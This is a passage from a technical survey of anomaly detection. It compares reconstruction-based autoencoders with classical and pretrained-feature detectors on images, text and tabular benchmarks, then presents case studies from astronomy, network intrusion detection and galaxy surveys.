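The problem with an isolation forest is that each split compares only one pixel with a threshold. With the usual depth limit of 8, a tree examines at most 8 of the 784 pixels in a digit image, and few pixels reveal on their own what the image shows.

An autoencoder compares the input with its reconstruction instead of with training images. If the network has learned to draw strokes in different positions, it reconstructs the shifted 1 in its new position and the error stays low. Image autoencoders also usually have convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position, so they do not have to learn each stroke separately at each one.

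*Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2018) gives similar reasons for using neural networks. Classical detectors need hand-designed features to work well on images, and kernel methods such as the one-class SVM are slow to train on large collections. Autoencoders were the most common deep detectors at the time. Their main difficulty, according to the paper, was choosing how far to compress the data.

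### One-class tests on images

The paper's alternative is Deep SVDD, which scores an image by how far its code is from a fixed centre *c*. Training pulls the codes *φ*(*x*) of normal images towards this centre by minimising

(1/*N*) · ∑ᵢ ‖*φ*(*x*ᵢ) − *c*‖² + a penalty on large weights

The network could reach a perfect training score by giving every image the same output. To prevent this, Ruff and colleagues fix the centre before training and leave out the constant (bias) terms that would let the network ignore its input.

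The tests used one class of images for training and treated all the other classes as anomalies. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) reprints mean AUROCs on MNIST digits of 0.948 for Deep SVDD, 0.923 for the isolation forest and 0.913 for the one-class SVM. The classical detectors did better than one might expect from the argument about pixels, because MNIST digits are centred and all the same size.

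*Anomaly Detection using One-Class Neural Networks* (2018) repeats the test and also includes an autoencoder. The table shows the AUROC for five of the digits and for a harder task, where the normal images are photographs of stop signs and the anomalies are stop signs altered to fool a classifier.

| Normal images | Autoencoder | Deep SVDD | One-class SVM | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
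| Digit 0 | 0.999 | 0.978 | 0.968 | 0.953 |
| Digit 1 | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.994 |
| Digit 2 | 0.966 | 0.887 | 0.793 | 0.732 |
| Digit 3 | 0.984 | 0.883 | 0.859 | 0.813 |
| Digit 8 | 0.970 | 0.903 | 0.887 | 0.751 |
| Stop signs | 0.791 | 0.671 | 0.525 | 0.534 |

The autoencoder leads in every row, and its lead is largest where the normal images vary most. It did not lead on CIFAR-10 photographs, for which *Deep Variational Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (2019) lists mean AUROCs of 0.620 for the one-class SVM, 0.609 for Deep SVDD, 0.600 for the isolation forest and 0.562 for the autoencoder. The SVM had an unfair advantage because its settings were tuned on a tenth of the test data, but the isolation forest did not. All four scores are so close to chance that the detectors would be of little practical use on these images.

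Image comparisons sometimes run classical detectors on transformed inputs rather than raw pixels. *A Joint Representation Learning and Feature Modeling Approach for One-class Recognition* (2021) applies the one-class SVM and the isolation forest to principal components rescaled to equal variance, which already removes some of the redundancy between neighbouring pixels.

### Unfamiliar digits with low errors

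Even on MNIST, the autoencoder's results vary greatly with its design. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) trained autoencoders on one digit at a time, using ten latent sizes from 2 to 798 dimensions, in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*. With 8 as the normal digit, their best AUROC from reconstruction error was 0.778, compared with 0.970 in the table above.

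Denouden and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 latent values only on images of the digit zero. It reconstructed some images of other digits with lower error than at least 48% of the zeros in the test set. A threshold low enough to flag those images would also flag about half of the zeros. The researchers saw the same behaviour in networks of different depths and sizes.

Their explanation is that these digits are on-manifold anomalies, whose latent codes are far from those of any training image. The remedy is to add the code's Mahalanobis distance from the mean training code to the reconstruction error:

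score = *D*(code)/*σ*_D + error/*σ*_e

The two divisors are the standard deviations of the distance *D* and of the error on held-out normal images, so neither term dominates. The score combines nonlinear versions of the *T*² and *Q* statistics that engineers use with PCA.

When each network used the latent dimension that worked best for plain reconstruction error, the added distance raised AUROC for eight of the ten digits, made almost no difference for the digit 1, and lowered AUROC from 0.920 to 0.802 for the digit 5. The mean over all ten digits therefore rose only from 0.917 to 0.928.

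The gain is much larger when the latent dimension is poorly chosen, as the AUROCs for two of the digits show.

| Latent dimension | Zeros: error only | Zeros: with distance | Twos: error only | Twos: with distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.948 | 0.983 | 0.872 | 0.820 |
| 4 | 0.983 | 0.984 | 0.900 | 0.918 |
| 8 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.810 | 0.929 |
| 16 | 0.979 | 0.995 | 0.827 | 0.938 |
| 32 | 0.957 | 0.994 | 0.738 | 0.932 |
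| 64 | 0.944 | 0.994 | 0.696 | 0.937 |
| 128 | 0.854 | 0.972 | 0.715 | 0.871 |
| 256 | 0.954 | 0.962 | 0.699 | 0.787 |
| 512 | 0.848 | 0.773 | 0.691 | 0.662 |
| 798 | 0.905 | 0.802 | 0.652 | 0.599 |

For the twos, reconstruction error works best with 4 latent values and gets much worse as the number increases. With the distance added, any size from 8 to 64 gives almost the same result, which is useful when there are no anomalies available for choosing the latent dimension. Above about 256 values, adding the distance makes detection worse, possibly because such a large covariance is hard to estimate from a few thousand images.

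The effect is even larger at high recall. For the autoencoder trained on twos with 64 latent values, catching 95% of the other digits by reconstruction error meant flagging every two in the test set. The combined score reduced this false-positive rate from 100% to 28%. The digit 1 is probably the main cause of the high rate. About one in eight of the unfamiliar images is a 1, so if the network reconstructs most ones better than any two, no useful threshold can reach 95% recall.

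Another remedy is to avoid decoding the input's own code. *Improving Novelty Detection using the Reconstructions of Nearest Neighbours* (Mesarcik, Ranguelova and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier findings that an autoencoder trained only on eights also learns to rebuild ones, threes, sixes and sevens. The paper's method finds the training codes nearest to the input's code, decodes those instead, and compares the results with the input. An autoencoder trained on every digit except 2 can rebuild a 2, but the decoded neighbours look like other digits, so the error is high. The score also includes the average distance to the neighbouring codes. The method raised AUROC by up to 8% with one normal class and up to 17% with several, but it has to search the stored training codes for every new image.

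### Why simple images are easy to rebuild

The digit 1 is another example of complexity bias, because simple images get low reconstruction errors whatever they show. A compressor that stored only the average colour of each 4 × 4 block of a 32 × 32 photograph would keep 192 of its 3,072 numbers. It would reproduce a clear sky or a plain wall almost perfectly but lose the detail in a cat's fur and whiskers. If the normal images were cats, the wall would get a lower anomaly score than the cats.

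A trained autoencoder is more flexible than this, but it also uses its code first for the broad patches of light and dark that account for most of the variation between photographs. All kinds of images share these patches, and a smooth image needs little else to be reconstructed well. This explanation fits the CIFAR-10 autoencoder that did far worse than chance at detecting house numbers. It also fits a result in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), where each kind of clothing in Fashion-MNIST is the normal class in turn. An autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.91 with trousers as the normal class but 0.45 with sandals, whose straps and gaps are harder to reconstruct than the plain shapes of most other clothes. Deep SVDD, which does not use reconstruction, had an AUROC of 0.92 with sandals.

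Reconstruction error depends on contrast as well as detail. If a linear autoencoder has no constant terms, halving every pixel value in an image halves each pixel's error and reduces the mean squared error to a quarter. The autoencoder reconstructs an all-black image, where every pixel is zero, with no error.

Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, extends this argument to ReLU networks. Within any region where the same units are active, the network's output is *x̂* = *Γx* + *b* for some matrix *Γ* and constant vector *b*. The error therefore has an upper limit:

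‖*x* − *x̂*‖ ≤ ‖*I* − *Γ*‖ · ‖*x*‖ + ‖*b*‖

The limit rises roughly in proportion to the input's length ‖*x*‖, so an input with small values cannot have an error much larger than ‖*b*‖, though an input with large values may still have a small error.

Zhou also argues that pixels are a poor thing to rebuild, because most of their detail has nothing to do with whether an image is familiar. The proposed detector works on the internal values of a classifier already trained on the normal classes:

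1. Take the classifier's activations just before its output layer.
2. Turn them into one score per class, and then into class probabilities. The probabilities are the latent code.
3. Rebuild the class scores from the probabilities, and the activations from the class scores, with two separate decoders.
4. Divide each error by the length of the vector being rebuilt.
5. Compare the two errors and the highest class probability with their usual values on normal images, and multiply the results into one score.

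Step 4 matters most because classifiers tend to produce weaker activations for unfamiliar images, so the plain error would be lower for anomalies. Zhou shows this by changing an existing autoencoder-based detector one part at a time. The normal images come from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The table gives AUROC for two sets of anomalies and the mean over all five sets.

| Version | Tiny ImageNet crops | LSUN crops | Mean of five sets |
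|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild pixels, plain error | 0.892 | 0.700 | 0.863 |
| Rebuild activations, plain error | 0.367 | 0.075 | 0.574 |
| Rebuild activations, relative error | 0.986 | 0.981 | 0.965 |
| Class probabilities as the code | 0.991 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
| Two decoders (full method) | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.986 |

With plain reconstruction error, the detector ranked nearly all the LSUN crops as more normal than the in-distribution images. Dividing the error by the length reversed that ranking.

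Unlike an ordinary autoencoder, the method needs class labels for the normal images, and its accuracy depends on how confident the classifier is. With a different classifier trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC on resized LSUN images was 0.972, compared with 0.994 and 0.998 for two other methods.

### Features from large pretrained networks

Zhou's classifier learned from the normal data itself. More recent detectors use a large network already trained on a huge general collection of images. They leave this network unchanged and work on the embeddings it computes, whose values are often called features. Images with similar content get similar features even if their pixels differ, so the distance between features is again a useful measure of similarity.

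*How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* (Yi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares both approaches on MVTec AD and VisA, two collections of photographs of industrial products with and without defects. The training images show no defects.

| Detector | What it scores | MVTec AD | VisA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | Error on pixels | 0.691 | 0.780 |
| PaDiM | Mahalanobis distance of pretrained features | 0.967 | 0.906 |
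| PatchCore | Nearest-neighbour distance of pretrained features | 0.989 | 0.947 |
| SubspaceAD | PCA reconstruction error of pretrained features | 0.992 | 0.982 |

The best detector in this table uses the simplest, linear form of reconstruction error. *SubspaceAD* (2026) divides an image into patches, computes the features of each with the large network DINOv2, and fits PCA to the patch features of a few normal images. Reconstruction error can therefore work very well, and pixel autoencoders do poorly largely because they reconstruct pixels.

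### MaRS and the shape of the residual

A nonlinear autoencoder can also reconstruct pretrained features, but it has not reliably done better than PCA. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, attribute this to how detectors add up the error in the residual *r* = *z* − *ẑ*, where *z* is an image's features and *ẑ* is their reconstruction. Squared error weights every direction of the residual equally. But on normal images, the autoencoder consistently makes large errors in some directions and almost none in others, so a small error is stronger evidence of an anomaly in a direction where errors are usually near zero.

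MaRS therefore scores the residual by its squared Mahalanobis distance:

*s(x)* = *r*ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ *r* = ∑ᵢ (*u*ᵢᵀ*r*)² / *λ*ᵢ

Here *Σ* is the covariance of the residuals on normal training images, *u*ᵢ are its principal directions, and *λ*ᵢ is the variance of normal residuals along *u*ᵢ.

In the three-variance example with one latent value, plain reconstruction error caught only 5.8% of anomaly B, while scoring the same residual by Mahalanobis distance caught 99.6%. Recall for anomaly A stayed at 5%, because the autoencoder reconstructs its shift perfectly and leaves no residual. Denouden and colleagues' distance between latent codes measures the shift that the residual misses. For a linear autoencoder, the squared Mahalanobis distances of the code and the residual add up to the squared distance that the elliptic envelope uses.

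Di Salvo and colleagues tested MaRS on medical images, using 384 features per image from a pretrained network and an autoencoder with 128 latent values. There were five tests:

- Tissue, scanner: the normal data are images of cells from tumour slides, and the anomalies are similar images from other scanners.
- Tissue, near: the anomalies come from other cancer types or species.
- Tissue, far: the anomalies come from unrelated kinds of cell sample.
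- X-ray: the normal data are chest X-rays of adults, and the anomalies are those of children.
- Skin: the normal data are lesions that do not arise from pigment cells, and the anomalies are lesions that do.

| Detector | Tissue, scanner | Tissue, near | Tissue, far | X-ray | Skin | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaRS | 0.934 | 0.834 | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.592 | 0.860 |
| Mahalanobis distance, by class | 0.926 | 0.838 | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.572 | 0.853 |
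| PCA residual | 0.921 | 0.829 | 1.000 | 0.929 | 0.573 | 0.850 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.909 | 0.801 | 1.000 | 0.906 | 0.574 | 0.838 |
| One-class SVM | 0.877 | 0.812 | 0.999 | 0.918 | 0.493 | 0.820 |
| Autoencoder, plain error | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.999 | 0.927 | 0.509 | 0.816 |

The plain autoencoder ranks last, slightly behind the one-class SVM. MaRS uses an autoencoder of the same design, but its mean AUROC is 0.045 higher. Its lead over the Mahalanobis distance of the features themselves is statistically significant but only 0.007. Unlike that method, MaRS doesn't need class labels.

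Its false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, whichever class counts as positive, still averaged 43%. No detector did well on the skin images, where the training set contained only 1,535 varied lesions.

Further experiments support the explanation. On the tissue images, fewer than a third of the residual's directions held over 90% of its variance on normal images. Anomalies differed from normal images mainly in the other, low-variance directions, where the ratio of their mean squared residual to that of normal images was 1.64 times as high as in the high-variance directions. MaRS also lost little accuracy on the X-ray and skin images when the number of features doubled to 768, while the by-class Mahalanobis distance generally got worse.

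MaRS did worse when the pretrained network's final normalisation step evened out the scale of the features, because this weakens the differences in variance that the score relies on. The same step helped the other methods. An engineer comparing these detectors should therefore use the features, normalised or not, that work best for each one.

### Text as embeddings

Detectors of unusual texts nearly always work on learned features, because text has no numerical features until a language model turns it into an embedding. In *NLP-ADBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) made eight data sets from collections of news, reviews, messages and emails by treating one category, such as spam or entertainment news, as anomalous. They trained each detector on 70% of the normal texts, using embeddings from BERT, an older language model, and from a larger OpenAI model.

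*Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2026) compares detectors, including the one-class SVM, on 12 data sets with 33 embeddings. The table gives mean AUROCs. Its last column uses the best embedding for each detector and data set.

| Detector | NLP-ADBench, BERT | NLP-ADBench, OpenAI | Text-ADBench, all embeddings | Text-ADBench, best embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOF | 0.689 | 0.820 | 0.783 | 0.882 |
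| Autoencoder | 0.627 | 0.748 | 0.789 | 0.895 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | – | – | 0.777 | 0.907 |
| One-class SVM | – | – | 0.747 | 0.897 |
| Isolation forest | 0.561 | 0.547 | 0.680 | 0.805 |

In NLP-ADBench, LOF beat the autoencoder on all eight data sets with OpenAI embeddings and on seven with BERT embeddings. In Text-ADBench, the two performed almost equally well. LOF has also done well on tabular data when the training data was clean.

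The isolation forest is last in every column. A text's topic is spread over many of the hundreds or thousands of values in its embedding, so a split on one value does little to separate texts. The isolation forest was also the only detector in the table that did not improve with the larger embedding. However, some of its NLP-ADBench figures may be copying errors, since three of them match other detectors' results on the same data sets to four decimal places.

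NLP-ADBench's precision figures may also be unreliable. On a data set of emotional messages, the autoencoder has an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.836 and an AUROC of 0.707. No single ranking can have both values when about 10% of the test data are anomalies.

Xiao and Fan conclude from the best-embedding results that deep detectors have no advantage over simpler ones on text. But choosing the best embedding requires labelled anomalies. Without them, expected performance is closer to the average over all embeddings, where the autoencoder scores slightly higher than the other detectors. In a smaller test with 1,000 training texts and embeddings from the language model Mistral 7B, the autoencoder also scored higher than nearest-neighbour distance (0.811 versus 0.792).

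The choice of embedding often matters more than the choice of detector. On spam text messages, the average AUROC over the detectors ranged from 0.40 with GloVe, which gives each word a fixed list of numbers, to 0.91 with one version of Llama 2.

The type of anomaly matters just as much. The autoencoder's average AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.96 when the anomalies were encyclopedia entries on a different subject, but 0.54 when they were negative IMDB film reviews among positive ones. Both kinds of review discuss plots and actors, so their embeddings lie close together. Xiao and Fan also asked Mistral 7B how unusual each text was, after showing it 100 normal examples. Its AUROC on the film reviews was 0.73, but its mean over all 12 data sets was only 0.56, though larger models might do better.

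Compressing embeddings can remove information a detector needs. When Li and colleagues used PCA to reduce the OpenAI embeddings from 3,072 values to 768, LOF's AUROC on news articles fell from 0.896 to 0.798. PCA discards the directions with the least variance, which are also the ones where MaRS found anomalies easiest to see.

### Networks without any training

Yi and colleagues measured how much of the value of good features comes from training, using a detector called PRISM whose network keeps its random initial weights. For tabular data, PRISM passes each input through one random layer with 512 outputs, normalises the values, and applies a ReLU-like unit that shrinks negative values to 1% of their size. The score is the Mahalanobis distance of the result from the mean of the normal data.

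The nonlinear unit is essential because an invertible linear transformation, random or not, leaves every Mahalanobis distance unchanged. The unit can also turn a change in spread into a change in the average. Suppose a value averages zero for both normal inputs and anomalies, with a standard deviation of 1 for normal inputs and 1.41 for anomalies. After the unit removes most of the negative side, the average for anomalies is about 0.16 higher than the average for normal inputs.

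PRISM had the highest mean AUROC of 15 detectors on the 47 classical tables of ADBench, with half of the normal rows used as clean training data.

| Detector | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.864 |
| Autoencoder | 0.829 |
| Mahalanobis distance on the original features | 0.824 |
| Isolation forest | 0.798 |
| One-class SVM | 0.796 |

PRISM was significantly better than the autoencoder, the isolation forest and the one-class SVM, but not significantly better than the strongest recent methods. The trained autoencoder beat a plain Mahalanobis distance, which needs no network, by only 0.005, so training a network to reconstruct normal data added very little on these tables.

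For images, PRISM uses five random convolutional layers and computes a separate Mahalanobis distance at each position. Its AUROC was 0.929 on MVTec AD and 0.873 on VisA, compared with 0.691 and 0.780 for the variational autoencoder. Even on raw pixels, the same method of computing distances averaged 0.777 over the 27 product categories, while the variational autoencoder averaged about 0.73.

The scoring rule accounts for much of the success. On the same random image features, AUROC was 0.712 with plain distance from the mean, 0.793 with an isolation forest, 0.812 with nearest-neighbour distance and 0.904 with Mahalanobis distance. Researchers should therefore test random features with the same scoring rule before crediting a trained network for good detection.

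The comparison is limited because Yi and colleagues chose PRISM's settings using three of the tables and three of the product categories that also count towards its results. PRISM also scores each position separately, which suits products that always appear in the same place. It did much worse on some others, such as screws and capsules.

Pretraining on large image collections clearly improves detection. All the leading detectors in the product tests use pretrained features. When Yi and colleagues gave SubspaceAD's network random weights, its mean AUROC over the 27 categories fell from 0.988 to 0.685.

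## Case studies from science and industry

Benchmarks measure how detectors perform on average over many data sets. A case study starts from one practical problem, such as finding faulty battery cycles or rare objects in the sky. It often includes difficulties that benchmarks leave out, like measurement noise and the time people need to check alarms. How to interpret its results depends on how the researchers identified the anomalies. Some simulate them, some label them from better measurements, and others inspect the highest-scoring inputs and decide which are anomalies.

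### Carbon dioxide in exoplanet atmospheres

When a planet passes in front of its star, its atmosphere absorbs more light at some wavelengths than at others, depending on the gases in it. The planned Ariel space telescope will record the resulting spectra for about 1,000 planets, and fully analysing each spectrum takes a lot of computing time. *Hunting for "Oddballs" with Machine Learning* (Roman, Panek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether anomaly detectors could quickly pick out the atmospheres most worth studying.

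The researchers used 69,099 spectra, each with 52 values, and knew the exact composition of every atmosphere because the data were simulated. They counted an atmosphere as anomalous if carbon dioxide made up more than 5% of its five trace gases, and as normal if it made up less than 0.01%. They put atmospheres between these limits in neither group, which makes the task easier than a real search. However, carbon dioxide had been the hardest of four gases to detect in earlier work.

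Roman and colleagues added random noise of 10 to 50 parts per million (ppm) to the spectra. About 30 ppm is realistic for a space telescope. They then rescaled each spectrum to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and trained every detector on normal spectra only. The autoencoder compressed the 52 values in each spectrum to 8.

They compared the autoencoder's reconstruction error with a one-class SVM, LOF with 20 neighbours, and k-means, which summarises the normal data as 10 central points and scores an input by its distance from the nearest one. They ran these three detectors once on the spectra and once on the autoencoder's latent codes. The table gives the AUROC at each noise level.

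| Detector | 10 ppm | 20 ppm | 30 ppm | 50 ppm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.998 | 0.957 | 0.893 | 0.791 |
| One-class SVM on spectra | 0.973 | 0.950 | 0.913 | 0.824 |
| K-means on spectra | 0.981 | 0.972 | 0.948 | 0.884 |
| LOF on spectra | 0.996 | 0.941 | 0.842 | 0.660 |
| One-class SVM on codes | 0.999 | 0.989 | 0.964 | 0.878 |
| K-means on codes | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.954 |
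| LOF on codes | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.979 | 0.916 |

On the spectra, reconstruction error did better than all three classical detectors at a noise level of 10 ppm, but worse than k-means and the one-class SVM at 30 ppm. All three classical detectors did better on the codes than on the spectra at every noise level, and k-means on the codes lost the least accuracy as the noise increased.

### Why noise hurts the error more than the code

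Roman and colleagues briefly explain the result by saying that noise directly affects the input features. The geometry of a linear autoencoder explains it more fully.

If each of the 52 values has independent noise with variance *σ*², the noise is equally strong in every direction. The code covers 8 directions and the residual covers the other 44, so about 85% of the noise ends up in the residual, where it counts as reconstruction error.

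A constant amount of noise would do no harm, because the threshold would simply be higher. The problem is that the amount varies from one spectrum to the next:

- In the residual, noise adds 44*σ*² to the squared length on average, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 44) *σ*² = 9.4*σ*².
- In the code, it adds 8*σ*² on average, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 8) *σ*² = 4*σ*².

An anomaly that adds 20*σ*² to the squared length would stand out by about two standard deviations in the residual, but by five in the code. Raising the noise from 10 to 50 ppm multiplies *σ*² by 25, so the same anomaly would stand out by less than 0.1 standard deviations in the residual and by 0.2 in the code. The code's real advantage is smaller than this calculation suggests, because the codes of normal spectra also vary.

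The same reasoning may explain why LOF did so badly on noisy spectra. Noise adds an average of 104*σ*² to the squared distance between two spectra, but only 16*σ*² to the squared distance between their codes. When noise makes up most of every distance, all spectra are about equally far from their neighbours, so their LOF scores all approach 1.

### Running a classical detector on the codes

The hybrid method that did best on the noisy spectra has four steps:

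1. Train an autoencoder on normal data.
2. Use its encoder to turn each normal input into a latent code.
3. Fit a classical detector, such as LOF, to these codes.
4. Encode each new input and score its code with that detector.

Scoring does not need the decoder. The shorter codes also suit detectors that depend on distances.

However, the hybrid cannot use any information the encoder discards. In the three-variance example with two latent values, an elliptic envelope fitted to the codes would catch anomaly A but miss anomaly B, because B's shift leaves the code unchanged, while reconstruction error would catch B but miss A.

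For exoplanets, the hybrid could miss a sensor fault that corrupts a single value, or an unexpected gas that absorbs light only in a narrow band where normal spectra hardly vary. Carbon dioxide clearly changed the codes, though, even though the autoencoder's training data contained almost none of it. An unfamiliar feature can affect a nonlinear encoder's code, but training does not ensure that it will.

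Denouden and colleagues detected out-of-distribution images by combining an autoencoder's reconstruction error with the Mahalanobis distance between an image's latent code and those of the training data. The combined score covers both inputs that reconstruct poorly and inputs that reconstruct well but have unusual codes. In very noisy data, however, the reconstruction error could add more false alarms than correct detections.

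### Isolation forests on network traffic

Running an isolation forest on an autoencoder's codes did worse than using reconstruction error in a study of network intrusions. In *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Autoencoders for Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection*, Rasyidi, Alhussein and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders only on normal traffic from three public data sets with labelled attacks (UNSW-NB15, NSL-KDD and CIC-IDS2017), then scored new traffic with each method.

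Across many versions of an autoencoder with a simulated quantum-computing layer, reconstruction error had a mean AUROC of 0.904, compared with 0.828 for the isolation forest. Rasyidi and colleagues report the same trend for ordinary autoencoders. The best of these on each data set used reconstruction error and had an AUROC between 0.898 and 0.960.

Rasyidi and colleagues attribute the difference to training, which minimises the same error that later serves as the score. Two differences from the exoplanet study may also matter. Computers log traffic features such as packet counts almost exactly, so the code has little measurement noise to filter out. The choice of detector may have hurt the hybrid, because an isolation forest splits on one latent value at a time and the encoder can mix information across these values in arbitrary ways. Roman and colleagues did not test an isolation forest,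 and Rasyidi and colleagues tested no other detector on the codes, so comparing the two studies cannot separate the effect of the detector from that of the data.

Rasyidi and colleagues also tested detection of unfamiliar attacks. They trained an ordinary classifier on labelled attacks of every type but one, tested it on the missing type, and repeated this for each type. The table compares the classifier's AUROC with that of an ordinary autoencoder trained without any attacks. The ± values are standard deviations across attack types.

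| Detector | UNSW-NB15 | NSL-KDD | CIC-IDS2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, attack type missing from training | 0.935 ± 0.067 | 0.760 ± 0.271 | 0.850 ± 0.194 |
| Autoencoder | 0.833 ± 0.165 | 0.945 ± 0.047 | 0.846 ± 0.138 |

The autoencoder was much better on NSL-KDD, much worse on UNSW-NB15 and about equal on CIC-IDS2017. Labelled attacks can therefore help a detector find new kinds of attack, but only if the new kinds resemble the labelled ones closely enough.

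### Rare objects in a stream of sky alerts

The Zwicky Transient Facility (ZTF), a sky survey in California, issues about a million alerts a night for objects that have changed in brightness. In *Anomaly Hunter for Alerts (AHA)*, Iskandarli, Lintott and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders to find the most unusual alerts. They used common types of supernova, or exploding star, as normal data. The anomalies included "exotic" objects, such as stars torn apart by black holes, galaxies with active centres, and exceptionally bright supernovae. The labels came from spectra taken by other astronomers.

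One autoencoder compressed 22 features, such as brightness, colour and distance from the nearest galaxy, to a code of 8 values. The ten test objects with the highest reconstruction errors included only one of the 43 exotic objects, a recall of 2.3%. Even a perfect ranking would have reached only 23%, because only ten objects were counted. The result is still poor, because if the test set contained a tenth of the 9,400 objects, as the paper describes, ten objects picked at random would include at least one exotic object about 37% of the time.

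Iskandarli and colleagues inspected the other nine objects and judged six anomalous for a different reason. These were ordinary supernovae that an automatic system had misclassified, matched to the wrong galaxy, or failed to match clearly to any galaxy. Counting these, seven of the ten were anomalies, which the paper calls a purity of 70%. The autoencoder was therefore more useful for finding catalogue errors than exotic objects. The paper does not give the purity of a random sample for comparison.

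The handling of missing data may have contributed. Iskandarli and colleagues entered a value such as −999 where the distance to the host galaxy was unknown, and they scaled every feature to lie between 0 and 1. If the scaling included that value, all the known distances would end up close to 1 and the missing ones at 0, so the feature would mostly record whether the distance was known.

A second autoencoder used images and a third used light curves, which show how brightness changes over time. The image autoencoder's top ten also included one exotic object, out of 10 in its test set, and had a purity of 40%. The light-curve autoencoder's top ten included one out of 12 and had a purity of 60%. The image autoencoder compressed its input by only a third, from 12,288 pixel values to 8,192. Its highest errors mostly came from noisy images and from objects whose host galaxy was faint or invisible.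 No anomaly appeared in more than one autoencoder's top ten.

Iskandarli and colleagues then ran all three on live alerts for 25 days in December 2025, with thresholds based on the test results. The autoencoders flagged about 690 objects, counting an object once for each autoencoder that flagged it. The researchers had to inspect 313 by hand, or about 13 a day. They recommended 175 for further observation and gave 87 the highest priority.

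Measurement problems produced many of the alarms. The feature autoencoder's largest reconstruction errors came mainly from unreliable estimates of how quickly an object was brightening or fading. Purity on the live alerts ranged from 47% for images to 97% for light curves, but an object counted as anomalous whenever a separate program classified it as something other than a supernova, and that program misclassifies some objects.

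The Vera C. Rubin Observatory will produce about ten times as many alerts as ZTF. If the same share needed inspection, people would have to inspect about 125 objects a day. Iskandarli and colleagues also expect early Rubin data to contain more false detections, because the observatory will not yet have good reference images of the whole sky. They recommend building a new training set from Rubin alerts instead of reusing the one from ZTF.

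### How the threshold changes recall for each type of star

Lowering the threshold finds more anomalies but gives astronomers more objects to check. Quispe-Huaynasi, Roig and colleagues (2026), in *J-PLUS*, measured this trade-off for several types of star. Their autoencoder compressed the brightness of a star in 12 colour filters to 5 values. They trained it on most of a sample of 2.7 million stars, without removing unusual ones, and then scored the whole sample.

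They set the threshold at one standard deviation above the mean error, which flagged about 63,000 stars. To identify these, they grouped stars with similar colours on a map and looked them up in existing catalogues. The table shows how many candidates of each type would remain with a stricter threshold.

| Type of candidate | 1 standard deviation | 2 standard deviations | 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
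| Cataclysmic variables | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| White dwarfs paired with ordinary stars | 303 | 303 | 300 |
| Low-mass stars | 16,698 | 10,597 | 7,599 |
| Carbon stars | 102 | 34 | 11 |
| White dwarfs polluted by heavier elements | 5 | 2 | 2 |

A cataclysmic variable is a white dwarf that pulls gas from a companion star. All 51 candidates of this type had reconstruction errors far above the threshold, but raising the threshold from one standard deviation to three would lose 89% of the carbon-star candidates. Anyone who chose the threshold using only cataclysmic variables would see no loss of recall.

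These figures do not measure full recall, because nobody knows how many stars of each type had errors below the lowest threshold. The large number of low-mass stars also shows that a high error does not make an object scientifically rare. Quispe-Huaynasi and colleagues describe their outliers as objects that were missing from the training data or underrepresented in it. Their search still produced candidates that earlier studies had not reported, including 19 carbon stars, 11 cataclysmic variables and 170 white dwarfs paired with ordinary stars.

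### Overlapping galaxies

Ground-based telescopes sometimes record two overlapping galaxies as one because the atmosphere blurs their images. These unrecognised blends distort measurements of galaxies' shapes and distances. In *Catalog-Based Detection of Unrecognized Blends in Deep Optical Ground Based Imaging*, Liang, Adari and von der Linden (2026) tried to find these blends using ten catalogue features: eight colours, one brightness and one size. Sharper images from the Hubble Space Telescope provided labels for 138,844 galaxies, about 17% of which were blends.

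In one study, researchers trained an elliptic envelope, LOF, an isolation forest and a one-class SVM on galaxies that were not blends. They did not test an autoencoder. They measured recall and cost, the share of all galaxies that a detector removes. Removing galaxies at random gives a recall equal to the cost.

LOF did best of the four but was only slightly better than random removal, and the elliptic envelope was worse than random. Liang and colleagues tested the one-class SVM at only one threshold because they considered it impossible to adjust, although they could have ranked the galaxies by the SVM's decision value. By comparison, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, was trained on labelled blends and found about 33% of the blends when it removed 10% of all galaxies. To find about 90% of the blends, it had to remove 55%.

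Liang and colleagues expected many blends to have colours that no single galaxy could produce, but found that blends often share their features with normal galaxies. This is partly because each colour of a blend always lies between the colours of the galaxies in it. A colour measures the ratio of a galaxy's light in two wavelength bands. If one galaxy gives 1 unit of blue light and 4 of red, and another gives 2 of each, their red-to-blue ratios are 4 and 1. Together they give 3 units of blue and 6 of red, a ratio of 2. Blending therefore cannot produce an extreme value in any single colour. It may even move colours towards the average, which would explain why the elliptic envelope did worse than chance.

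The same detectors gave different results when Liang and colleagues changed the definition of an anomaly. Astronomers often estimate a galaxy's redshift, which indicates its distance, from its colours. The new anomalies were 804 galaxies whose estimates were badly wrong compared with more accurate measurements from spectra.

The best method on this task scored each galaxy by its distance from the closest of 3,072 typical feature combinations, much like k-means in the exoplanet study. When it removed 10% of the galaxies, it found 35% of the redshift errors but only 18% of the blends. LOF was only slightly worse on the redshift errors. The random forest, still trained to find blends, was barely better than chance. The isolation forest was no better than chance when it removed few galaxies but did well once it removed more than 40% of them, while the elliptic envelope and the one-class SVM were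 worse than chance. Galaxies with wrong redshifts tend to lie in sparse areas of the data, where detectors of unusual inputs can find them.

### Faulty battery cycles

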